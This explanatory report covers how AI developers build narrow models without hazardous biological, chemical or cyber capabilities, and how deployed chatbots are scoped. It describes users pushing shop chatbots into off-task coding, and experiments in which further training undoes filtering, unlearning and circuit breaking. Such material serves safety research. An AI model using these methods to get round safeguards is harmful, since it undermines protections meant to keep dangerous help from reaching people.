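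So far there is little sign that attackers are benefiting from AI tools that find security flaws. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports data from the security firm VulnCheck showing that, in the first half of 2026, flaws found with AI were no more or less likely to be exploited than others. This is mildly reassuring, but the AI systems named in the article include Project Glasswing, which only vetted defenders can use. The data are much weaker evidence of what would happen if anyone could download an equally good tool.

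The developer may be able to change the task instead. A student could take a flaw the user has already identified, along with the affected code, and return a repair. Anthropic lists this task as benign, and it would help with the part of the work that is falling behind. Some risk would remain, because attackers sometimes work out an exploit from a patch, but they can do that with any patch.

### A drug generator turned towards poisons

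Software that generates drug candidates can also generate toxic molecules, even though its intended output is a molecule that might treat a disease. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-development company, discovered this when a Swiss arms control conference invited it to speak about misuse. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company's software normally penalised toxic molecules. For the talk, the company made the software reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even worse. The researchers had spent decades using computers to improve health, and said that misuse had never occurred to them.

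Nobody made any of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is unknown. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, concludes that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a generator, not how dangerous its outputs were. Von Csefalvay (2022) was more hostile in *A different shade of grey*, and thought the fear unreasonable because the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. He has a point about uplift, since a person who wants a nerve agent doesn't need a new one and would still have to do all the work of making any molecule on the list.

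For a developer choosing tasks, though, the ease of redirection matters most. The score that the generator tries to maximise is also an input, and it is easy to forget when writing the specification. If customers can change the score, the permitted outputs include poisons and the task is hazardous in itself. If the developer fixes the score and runs the generator on its own servers, the task is only close to hazardous work. The developer has to keep the model files as well, because a customer who holds them can change the score, however narrow the model is. The company's researchers and their co-authors recommended a similar arrangement, in which developers offer models through a public interface and release the code and data on request.

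Predictors raise the same problem as generators. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* lists toxicity research among the areas of chemistry that have caused dual-use concern, although drug companies study toxicity to avoid poisoning patients. Steph Guerra, a policy researcher at RAND, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that some drug-discovery technology could become dangerous in the wrong hands. Open-source tools and data worry her more than companies' technology, because companies already restrict access to much of theirs. She suggested tiered access to the data most relevant to misuse. Owens notes that restricting public tools and data may slow science.

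### What Evo 2's missing viruses achieved

Few specialist biological models have documented safeguards against misuse. In *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The figure was 95% for frontier language models, the most capable general ones, and 1.4% for the rest. Epoch AI did not judge whether the safeguards work, and Hanke and colleagues believe that most biological models pose no substantial risk, so a missing safeguard often doesn't matter. But only 2.5% of the models had a documented risk assessment, so for nearly all of them nobody has published a reason to think the risk is low.

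Evo 2, a DNA sequence model from the Arc Institute, is one of the exceptions. Its makers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They wanted to reduce the risk of someone using the model to design a dangerous virus. As intended, Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect these viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well filtering holds up against someone who has the model's files. They trained Evo 2 further on viral sequences and scored how closely its ranking of mutations matched laboratory measurements, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its average score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 hours on one high-end processor, close to the result for ESM-2, a protein model whose makers had not filtered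 out these viruses. They also fitted a simple statistical model to the internal activity of the unchanged Evo 2. This did about as well as a model trained without filtering, so some of the skill had evidently survived even though it didn't show in Evo 2's ordinary outputs.

Further training on some viruses quickly improved Evo 2's predictions for a close relative that Wei and colleagues had held back, but when the held-back viruses were more distant relatives, the improvement was partial in one experiment and negligible in the other. Even 0.164 is a weak correlation, so the recovered model predicts only about as well as a mediocre unfiltered model.

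Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained their own versions of ESM-2 with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, filtering lowered the average correlation for viral mutations by 0.124 and left it about the same for non-viral mutations. The loss on viral mutations grew with model size, because filtered models gained only 36% as much as unfiltered models from being larger. On non-viral mutations, they gained 99% as much.

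This method is impressive at removing one skill while keeping related ones, but the effect doesn't last. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance for under 80 US dollars of computing, even in the largest model. Further training on non-viral proteins alone restored part of it. The cost rose with the size of the model, so the skill might be harder to restore in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one type of model and did not count the cost of finding suitable data. They also measured skill at predicting proteins, not the ability to cause harm. They conclude that developers may also need to control access to the model or the data.

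When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some families of viruses, the model's performance fell mostly on those families. This finding and Wei's results on close relatives suggest that a developer should exclude whole groups of related viruses rather than single species.

Excluding data from a student's training to limit misuse works only if the student's task doesn't require that data. A student that predicts the effects of viral mutations has to learn about viruses, so it couldn't do its task if the developer removed the viral data. Exclusion suits students with unrelated tasks, such as designing industrial enzymes, and it works best when customers don't receive the model's files. Developers filter the training text of language models for the same reason.

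### Viral shells and the skill of general models

Gene therapies often use adeno-associated viruses, which don't cause disease, to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Researchers alter the virus's outer shell to make it a better carrier, but some alterations stop the shell from forming. A student that predicted which alterations would work could save a laboratory many failed experiments. Anthropic warns that the same capability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so the task belongs in the hazardous group even though the virus in its specification is harmless.

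Skills like this may not be confined to specialist models. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants stressed that general models can put biological knowledge and problem-solving within reach of more people. Others focused on specialised tools, which may extend what sophisticated actors can do. If only specialist models had these skills, a developer could restrict access to those models and worry less about what its general assistant knows.

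Anthropic's test of shell prediction makes this harder to believe. The company gave its general models 1,000 unpublished shell sequences selected by Dyno Therapeutics and asked for the probability that each would form a working shell. In the main version, the models had no protein model to consult and no labelled examples to learn from. The score was

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{works}} > s_{\text{fails}})$$

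where $s_{\text{works}}$ is the probability the model gave to a randomly chosen sequence that does form a shell, and $s_{\text{fails}}$ the probability it gave to one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for the task, yet its Mythos-class models beat ESM-2 by reasoning alone. So did every Anthropic model tested from Claude Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Opus 4.8, Fable 5's original fallback, was among them.

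The comparison makes the general models look somewhat better than they are. Anthropic applied ESM-2 in a basic way, without adapting it to the task, and Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 is relatively poor on viral proteins compared with other protein models. Anthropic calls the task the simplest version of a much more complex prediction problem, and has no human scores for it. The result therefore shows that general models have overtaken a common off-the-shelf specialist model, but not that they have overtaken the best one. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large foundation models on specific tasks. Its example concerns general models of DNA rather than language models like Claude, so both findings can be true.

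General models can also use specialist models and build new ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, given protein-design tools and no human help, matched or beat skilled human operators. In a genomics project, it trained a model one-hundredth the size of one recently published in *Science* that outperformed the published model. Someone with access to such a general model without safeguards may not need the developer's specialist model.

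Some experts quoted by Bettelheim and Owens share Marcus's preference for single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, because autonomy adds uncertainty. A shell predictor is single-purpose but still belongs in the hazardous group, because a person misusing it can do the planning.

Before restricting a hazardous student, the developer should test the general assistant it already sells on the same task, with safeguards on. If the assistant or its fallback performs the task as well as the student would, restricting only the student achieves little. If the safeguards block the task, releasing the student publicly would give people the capability the safeguards were withholding.

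## Building a student without the hazardous capability

After choosing a harmless task, a developer still has to build a student that can do it and has little dangerous knowledge. Some methods remove the hazardous capability, while others only suppress it.

To tell which has happened, researchers measure how fast the student relearns. They train it further on the forbidden subject, usually a harmless stand-in such as medicine, and count how much text it needs to catch up with an unrestricted model. Then they do the same with a model that never studied the subject. If $T$ is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) that each model needs, the comparison is

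$$r = \frac{T_{\text{student}}}{T_{\text{untaught}}}$$

When $r$ is close to 1, the student has no head start over a beginner, so the developer has removed the capability for practical purposes. A value far below 1 means that much of the capability remains. Relearning is still possible even when $r$ is 1, because a large enough network can learn almost any subject from enough examples.

The ratio matters most if customers receive the model's files. Against attackers who can only send prompts, good suppression may often be enough.

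### Fine-tuning a small general model

The cheapest method is to fine-tune an existing small general model, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. Developers typically make specialised models this way (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, *On the creation of narrow AI*, 2025). But the small model already contains whatever it learned in its general training, and fine-tuning it on, say, a few thousand discharge letters does little to erase that.

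The developer could also train the model to behave as if it were ignorant. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under ideal conditions, with Korean standing in for hazardous knowledge. They trained a "reference" model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the reference model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the divergence between the two models was close to zero.

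The reference model's outputs now showed as little knowledge of Korean as the oracle's. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean, the reference model learned it much faster. They got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

Developers are unlikely to imitate ignorance better than this, so fine-tuning a model that already has the hazardous capability should count as suppressing that capability, even if the student's answers score perfectly on a test.

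Suppression can also fail by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual internal activity. Further training on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats quickly undid the protection. A hospital that trained a student further on its own letters might restore a dangerous capability without meaning to.

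### Training a fresh network on the teacher's outputs

A student that starts from random parameters has no hidden knowledge from earlier training. Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to match their oracle, and it relearned Korean at close to the oracle's speed. The two students had learned to match the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed must have come from their starting parameters.

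But the oracle knew almost no Korean, whereas a developer's real teacher knows the hazardous subject well. A student may pick up some of that knowledge even from harmless examples, as Hinton's digit student learned about 3s from examples of other digits. The developer can reduce the risk by using only text that belongs to the task, but some tasks may be very hard to learn from such narrow data.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how this can happen. Each example contains 64 bits and four switches, and each switch controls its own group of four bits. If one switch is on, the correct answer is the parity of its group, meaning whether the group contains an odd or even number of ones. If all four switches are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits together:

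$$y = x_1 \oplus x_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus x_{16}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{16}$ are the bits in the four groups, and $\oplus$ adds bits, giving 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even.

Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone had learned it after two billion examples.

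The composite task is so hard to learn on its own because training gets almost no signal that the network is on the right track. A network that tracks 15 of the 16 bits correctly still guesses right only half the time, since the last bit can reverse the answer. Learning the simple tasks makes the composite task easier. Suppose the four groups of bits contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones. A network that has learned the simple tasks can reduce these to the parities 1, 0, 1 and 1, and then needs only the parity of four values instead of 16.

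Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the composite task much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably, with 27 successes to 19. This fits the explanation, because the first layer can compute the group parities and the second can combine them.

Michaud and colleagues admit that the task is fairly contrived, and note that nobody needs to train a self-driving car on a broad collection of text. Extracting fields from invoices probably doesn't need much broad training either. Working out why an experiment failed might, because it draws on chemistry, statistics and knowledge of equipment. For tasks like that, the broad training that makes the student competent also teaches it hazardous knowledge. The developer can either train broadly and narrow the model afterwards, or remove hazardous material from the training data first.

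### Pruning the teacher

Pruning narrows a trained network by deleting parts of it. If each skill had its own neurons, the developer could delete the ones for hazardous skills and keep the rest.

To decide what to delete, Michaud and colleagues score each neuron $g$ by how much the network's error on the wanted task changes without it:

$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\big]\right|$$

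Here $L$ is the error, $\theta$ is the full network's parameters, $\theta_{-g}$ is the same parameters with neuron $g$ switched off, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples of the wanted task. They delete the lowest-scoring neurons first, then train the network briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage.

They tried this on networks that had learned two composite parity tasks, aiming to keep one and remove the other. Even after pruning as much as they could while preserving the wanted task, they could often recover some of the unwanted one, because the two skills were spread over overlapping sets of neurons. The amount of overlap depended on the random initialization, and in some networks pruning did remove the unwanted task permanently.

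A penalty added before pruning worked better in these small networks. Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task while also minimising

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i \in g}\theta_i^2}$$

which adds up the overall size of each neuron's weights. This penalty favours shrinking some neurons all the way to zero over shrinking every neuron a little. After this treatment, they could not recover the unwanted skill however much or little they pruned.

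They then compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. For recognising handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy, pruning a large network took less data than distilling a student of the same size. Pruning also reached 97% with smaller networks, while the other methods could not reliably do so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. For predicting Python code, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and distilled new students from Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned models reached a given error with far less data.

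Pruning probably works better than training a fresh student because the pruned model keeps useful features from its original training, while the fresh student has to learn them from scratch. Another finding from the same paper supports this explanation. After repair training, Llama models with randomly deleted parts did about as well as models pruned by score, so the advantage can't have come from careful selection of Python neurons.

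This is discouraging for safety because, if random deletion works equally well, pruning has not isolated the Python skill, and there is little reason to expect the remaining network to lack knowledge of other subjects. Michaud and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test their pruned digit and language models outside the narrow task. Their comparison supports pruning as an efficient way to make a small specialist, but leaves open whether the Python specialist could still answer questions about viruses. Inheriting parameters saves a lot of data, but it also let Lee's reference model relearn Korean quickly.

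### Unlearning before distilling

Lee and colleagues propose suppressing the capability in the teacher and then training a fresh student on its outputs. The teacher's parameters still contain the hazardous knowledge, but its outputs no longer show it, so the student has little of it to copy.

They tried three ways of suppressing the teacher, all of them forms of unlearning:

- Gradient difference raises the model's error on unwanted examples while lowering it on wanted ones.
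- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary when it reads unwanted text.
- RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the model's internal activity on unwanted text towards a random direction.

In the arithmetic experiment, maximum entropy cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%. Accuracy on addition and subtraction also fell, from 88% to 80%.

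Lee and colleagues then attacked three kinds of model by training them on the forbidden skill for 500 steps, each of which adjusts the parameters once. They tried ten training speeds and counted the one that worked best for the attacker. The unlearned teacher recovered the skill quickly. The fresh student distilled from it took much longer, and in some cases was nearly as resistant as the benchmark they were aiming for, a model trained from the start on filtered data.

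The student's resistance depends on how well the unwanted capability was suppressed in the teacher. In arithmetic, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, both worse than with maximum entropy. The student distilled from the RMU teacher also gained less resistance.

Training a fresh student costs a lot, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distillation. The damage follows the formula

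$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The terms are:

- $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$, the parameters of the unlearned model.
- $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of each old parameter to give up.
- $N$, fresh random values like those used to start a new network.
- $\beta$, which sets how large the random values are.
- $\theta_{\text{perturbed}}$, the parameters of the damaged copy.

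For example, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a parameter of 0.80 and a random value of 0.50 give a new parameter of $0.4 \times 0.80 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.35$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 leaves the unlearned model unchanged, while setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1 gives a randomly initialized network. In the experiments, a model repaired after using a higher $\alpha$ was harder to retrain but took more compute to repair. The value of $\beta$ mattered much less.

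At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires judging every document. The computing figure excludes training the original model, but a developer making students already has a teacher model to start from.

These results come from models of 100 million and 300 million parameters learning languages and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. UNDO made the model more resistant to relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance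 between resistance and usefulness, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the smaller experiments.

They suspect that they trained the repaired model too little. For Gemma they could use only a mild setting, $\alpha = 0.25$. At 0.35 the model's MMLU score after repair was 0.37, down from 0.55 originally, and at 0.6 it was 0.25, no better than guessing. The repair used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training text. In the smaller experiments, repair at $\alpha = 0.6$ took 20–35% of the original text. The same share for Gemma would be 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. A large developer could afford that, but the experiment doesn't show that the strong setting would work on a model of Gemma's size.

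Lee's experiments also didn't test narrow students. The students had the same design as their teachers and learned from general text, because the aim was to keep every harmless ability. A student that only translates letters doesn't need most of that general knowledge, so it might tolerate a much higher $\alpha$ even with far less training data. This seems plausible, and a developer could check it cheaply on one student.

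### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous text out of the training data is especially useful for tasks that need broad training, because a filtered general model can still learn chemistry, statistics and most of biology. The developer can then fine-tune that model for the task, and the resulting student will have less hidden hazardous knowledge. The developer can also build many students from one filtered model without repeating the filtering and pretraining for each.

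*Deep Ignorance* is the largest public test of this approach. EleutherAI trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Its filter first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms that another language model compiled from about 24,000 papers related to biological threats. If a document contains at least two of these terms, ModernBERT, a small classifier, then classifies it as hazardous or not. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

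The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used the classifier in the last part of training, which kept more harmless science in the data.

A model can score 46% on the biology part of WMDP by always choosing the longest answer, so EleutherAI dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. It also ran another version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects didn't suffer.

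The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times more than earlier defences could. Training on Wikipedia didn't restore the missing knowledge either.

The protection looks weaker when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reverse it for less than 100 dollars in computing if suitable training text is available. EleutherAI agrees that computing is cheap and expects the text to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over 200,000 dollars to make. An attacker wouldn't need to reproduce all of that, and most of the relevant data for proteins are public. Filtering should therefore work much better against someone who lacks the data than against a specialist who has it.

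EleutherAI also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the training data, hoping the models would learn the wrong facts. This often improved the filtered models' scores, possibly because they learned enough about the subject, even from false information, to guess well.

Anthropic has tested filtering on a wider range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the share of above-chance performance that filtering removed was

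$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 33\%$$

The filtered model showed no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge. But it retained two thirds of the measured harmful knowledge, and the unfiltered model had little of it to begin with. Chen and colleagues left resistance to further training for later work.

In their tests, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content did best on artificial documents, slightly ahead of a much smaller fine-tuned classifier. But on real training data, adding the large model as a second check made the filter worse, and a model trained on the filtered data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. A developer therefore has to judge a filter by training at least a small model on the filtered data.

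Commercial developers already filter training data to some extent. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model, which anyone can download, the company filtered harmful content from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge (quoted in Fortune, 2025). EleutherAI complains that developers who mention such filtering don't say precisely what they removed or how they judged whether the filtering worked.

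### Finer filters and active suppression

A filter that discards whole documents loses harmless text and misses hazardous passages in documents that look safe. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the subject to remove and trying to preserve biology. In the stricter version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict.

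At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For the document-filtered model, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, but by less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine.

Rathi and Radford then retrained their models on medical papers. A model treated with RMU caught up using about one-thirteenth as many tokens as the strictly token-filtered one. If the token-filtered model counts as untaught, the RMU model has an $r$ of about 0.08, a clear case of suppression. By the same standard, the document-filtered model has an $r$ of only about 0.12. Document filtering evidently let through a good deal of medical text, so a developer that discards obviously hazardous documents shouldn't assume the student is untaught.

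Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further and train the model against the forbidden subject while it is still learning everything else. They first remove medical documents from the training data. Then, after every 50 ordinary steps, they take one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In its simplest form, this step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

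where $\nabla L_{\text{medical}}$ is the direction in which the error on medical text rises fastest, $\eta$ is the normal step size and $c$ makes the step larger. Ordinary training subtracts such a term, so the plus sign reverses the learning.

For models with about a billion parameters, Glarou and Jaggi counted how much medical text each one needed to catch up with an unfiltered model:

| Method | Tokens needed | Increase in error on medical questions before retraining |
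|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.27 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 4.69 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 3.04 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 4.09 |

The RMU model had the lowest score on hazardous questions before the attack, but it resisted the attack for less than a tenth as long as the model with suppression during training. A developer that chose a student by that score would have picked the less resistant model.

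In absolute terms, these models were all easy to retrain. A hundred thousand tokens is about one novel, and two million is about twenty. These figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, partly because the two projects measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a small model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size, and some of that improvement may come from learning how such papers are written. When they continued the attack on their two largest models, the versions trained with suppression still did worse on medical questions than those with filtering alone, so a model could match the prediction score without recovering all the knowledge.

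It is unclear how these defences would behave in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that bigger language models need a smaller share of their original training effort to relearn medicine. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for filtered protein models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering barely changed as models grew, while the amount needed to undo their own method rose more than fivefold. They warn that their results do not establish the same trend for larger models or for genuinely hazardous subjects.

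The average amount of computing needed to restore removed capabilities can also obscure how quickly the most worrying ones return. In Maiwald's 650-million-parameter protein model, restoring performance on pathogens of concern took less than half the computing needed for the slowest group, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. Developers should measure relearning separately for the few subjects that worry them most.

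Anthropic warns that some dual-use skills could be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or modular pretraining to separate them cleanly. Modular pretraining confines hazardous knowledge to removable parts of a network.

### Hazardous text in the prompt

A student that was never trained on text about a pathogen can still use a paper that someone pastes into its prompt. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for anyone but an expert to answer without the abstracts, but the filtered models answered well when the right abstract was in the prompt.

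Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the abstracts, none of the defences worked.

How much uplift this gives depends on the student's other abilities. EleutherAI points out that a person who can find the text could read it without the model. A student that only repeats facts from the page therefore adds little, while one that can explain the method and adapt it to different equipment might add a lot. Filtering facts out of the training data doesn't remove that general reasoning ability, so a small student with a narrow skill has an advantage here over a filtered general model.

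### Choosing a method

For a simple task such as invoice extraction, the best choice is probably to train a new network only on the teacher's outputs for that task. If the task needs broader knowledge, the developer can start from a small general model trained on filtered data and fine-tune it on the teacher's outputs. In both cases, the developer should either check those outputs for hazardous material or first use unlearning to remove the hazardous subject from the teacher, since a capable teacher could reintroduce the material that filtering removed.

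Fine-tuning or pruning an unfiltered model is cheaper and may be acceptable when the developer keeps the files. If customers will receive the files, the developer should first run a relearning test and compare the student with an untaught model of the same size.

| Method | What it removes | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a small general model | Little or nothing; unwanted knowledge is at most suppressed | Lowest | Further training restores the capability quickly, sometimes by accident |
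| Fresh network trained on the teacher's outputs | Whatever the outputs don't convey | A full training run for a small model | May fail on tasks that need broad training; a capable teacher can pass on more than the examples contain |
| Pruning the teacher | Uncertain; skills share neurons | Less data than distillation | Nobody measured the pruned language models outside their task |
| Unlearning, then distilling into a fresh or damaged network | Most of the unlearned capability in small models | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting, with few labels | No clear lead over rival methods on hazardous knowledge in a two-billion-parameter model |
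| Filtering documents | Much of the targeted knowledge, but not skills it shares with harmless subjects | A new training run, plus under 1% for the filter in *Deep Ignorance* | Misses passages in innocent-looking documents; cheap to undo for someone with the right data |
| Filtering tokens | More of the targeted knowledge, with less harm to related subjects | A new training run and a token-level classifier | Tested only up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a stand-in |
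| Filtering with suppression during training | Makes relearning slower than filtering alone | A new training run with extra steps | About two million tokens undid it in a model with a billion parameters |

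## Limiting what a deployed student will answer

A student may contain knowledge its task doesn't require, even after careful training. The developer can limit the damage with scoping, which means making the model answer only requests that belong to its task. The developer can also design the interface so that off-task answers cannot reach the user.

### A shop's chatbot is often a general model

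A shop's chatbot is often a general model with a system prompt, an instruction that the shop places ahead of every conversation. Amazon, for example, says its shopping assistant Rufus uses two general models, Claude Sonnet and Amazon Nova, as well as a custom one. People easily mistake this kind of chatbot for a narrow model because it answers questions about one subject and evades others.

In December 2023, software engineer Chris White was looking at cars on the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, when he noticed that its chatbot was "powered by ChatGPT". According to VentureBeat, he asked it for a Python script to solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the chatbot wrote one. Other visitors then spent hours trying to get answers it was not meant to give. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports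 that the chatbot rejected many of these attempts, and the reporter saw logs that support this. The instruction therefore worked much of the time, but that is not enough if a misuser needs only one success.

The restaurant chain Chipotle had a similar problem with Pepper, its chatbot for taking burrito orders. Wright (2026), in *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, describes how developers found in March that Pepper would also answer complex coding questions and write Python. One developer worked out how the website communicated with Pepper, and another connected it to OpenCode, an open-source coding program, so that people could use it to write software for free. Chipotle soon changed the system to stop this. Pepper runs on Amelia, a conversation system from the company IPSoft, rather than on ChatGPT, but it could still write working Python, which taking burrito orders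 doesn't require.

Neither chatbot gave anyone dangerous help in these incidents. The incidents are also poor evidence against narrow students, because a student trained only to take burrito orders could not have written the code.

### Training a model to stay on task

Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, compared ways of scoping a model at IBM. They started with an accept set of requests that belong to the model's task and a reject set of requests that don't. If $f(x)$ is the model's response to request $x$, and $g$ is 1 when that response is a refusal and 0 otherwise, the aim is to make

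$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{accept}}\big[g(f(x))\big] \text{ small and } \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{reject}}\big[g(f(x))\big] \text{ large}$$

Yunis and colleagues measured the share of valid requests that the model wrongly rejects and the share of off-task requests that it correctly rejects. They also measured rejection on kinds of off-task request that never appeared in training. This last test matters most to a developer, who can't list everything users might ask.

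They tried five basic methods:

- A system prompt names the permitted task and tells the model to answer everything else with "I cannot answer that." The other four methods keep this prompt and add to it.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give the correct answer to each request in the accept set and the fixed refusal to each request in the reject set.
- Preference training gives the model two responses to each request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The better response is the real answer for a valid request and the refusal for an off-task one.
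- A probe, like the one Anthropic uses to screen cyber requests, leaves the model unchanged and decides from its internal activity whether to accept a request.
- Circuit breakers, which EleutherAI tried on hazardous text, here disrupt the model's internal activity on off-task requests.

Circuit breaking works by minimising two quantities. If $h$ is the model's internal activity on a request before training and $h'$ its activity on the same request afterwards, they are

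$$L_{\text{accept}} = \|h - h'\|^2 \qquad L_{\text{reject}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h, h')\big)$$

The first loss term keeps the model's activations on valid requests close to their original values. The second reaches zero once the activations on an off-task request point at a right angle to their original direction, or further away. The later layers then cannot use the activations they receive, and the model often repeats the same word fragment.

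Yunis and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning followed by circuit breaking. They tested all six approaches on Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, in two settings. In one, the model was allowed to do language tasks such as summarising and judging the tone of a review, and its reject set contained mathematics and program execution (working out what a described function returns). In the other, they swapped the allowed and rejected tasks. The unfamiliar requests were question answering and general instructions, such as a request for a recipe.

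| Method | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar requests rejected | Language tasks permitted: valid requests wrongly rejected | Mathematics and programs permitted: unfamiliar requests rejected | Mathematics and programs permitted: valid requests wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 42% | 10% | 28% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28% | 1% | 52% | 0% |
| Preference training | 54% | 1% | 78% | 1% |
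| Probe | 91% | 19% | 93% | 4% |
| Circuit breakers | 79% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 54% | 7% | 64% | 26% |

The system prompt let through more than half of the unfamiliar requests in both settings. When language tasks were permitted, supervised fine-tuning did even worse than the prompt alone, probably because the reject set then contained only mathematics and programs, so the model learned to refuse those rather than everything outside its task. Yunis and colleagues found more generally that fine-tuning works best when the reject set is diverse, while circuit breakers do relatively well when it is not. A developer should therefore collect off-task examples from as many subjects as possible, but doesn't need many from each, since most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples.

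Circuit breakers and probes rejected more unfamiliar requests than the other methods did, but they also rejected some valid ones. The circuit breakers' wrongful rejections seem to come from the system prompt, which wrongly rejected the same share. Circuit breakers also left the model no better at its task than the prompt did, whereas fine-tuning clearly improved it. Combining fine-tuning with circuit breakers kept that improvement but wrongly rejected 26% of valid requests when mathematics and programs were permitted, a rate that would be too high for a use such as translating a hospital's letters.

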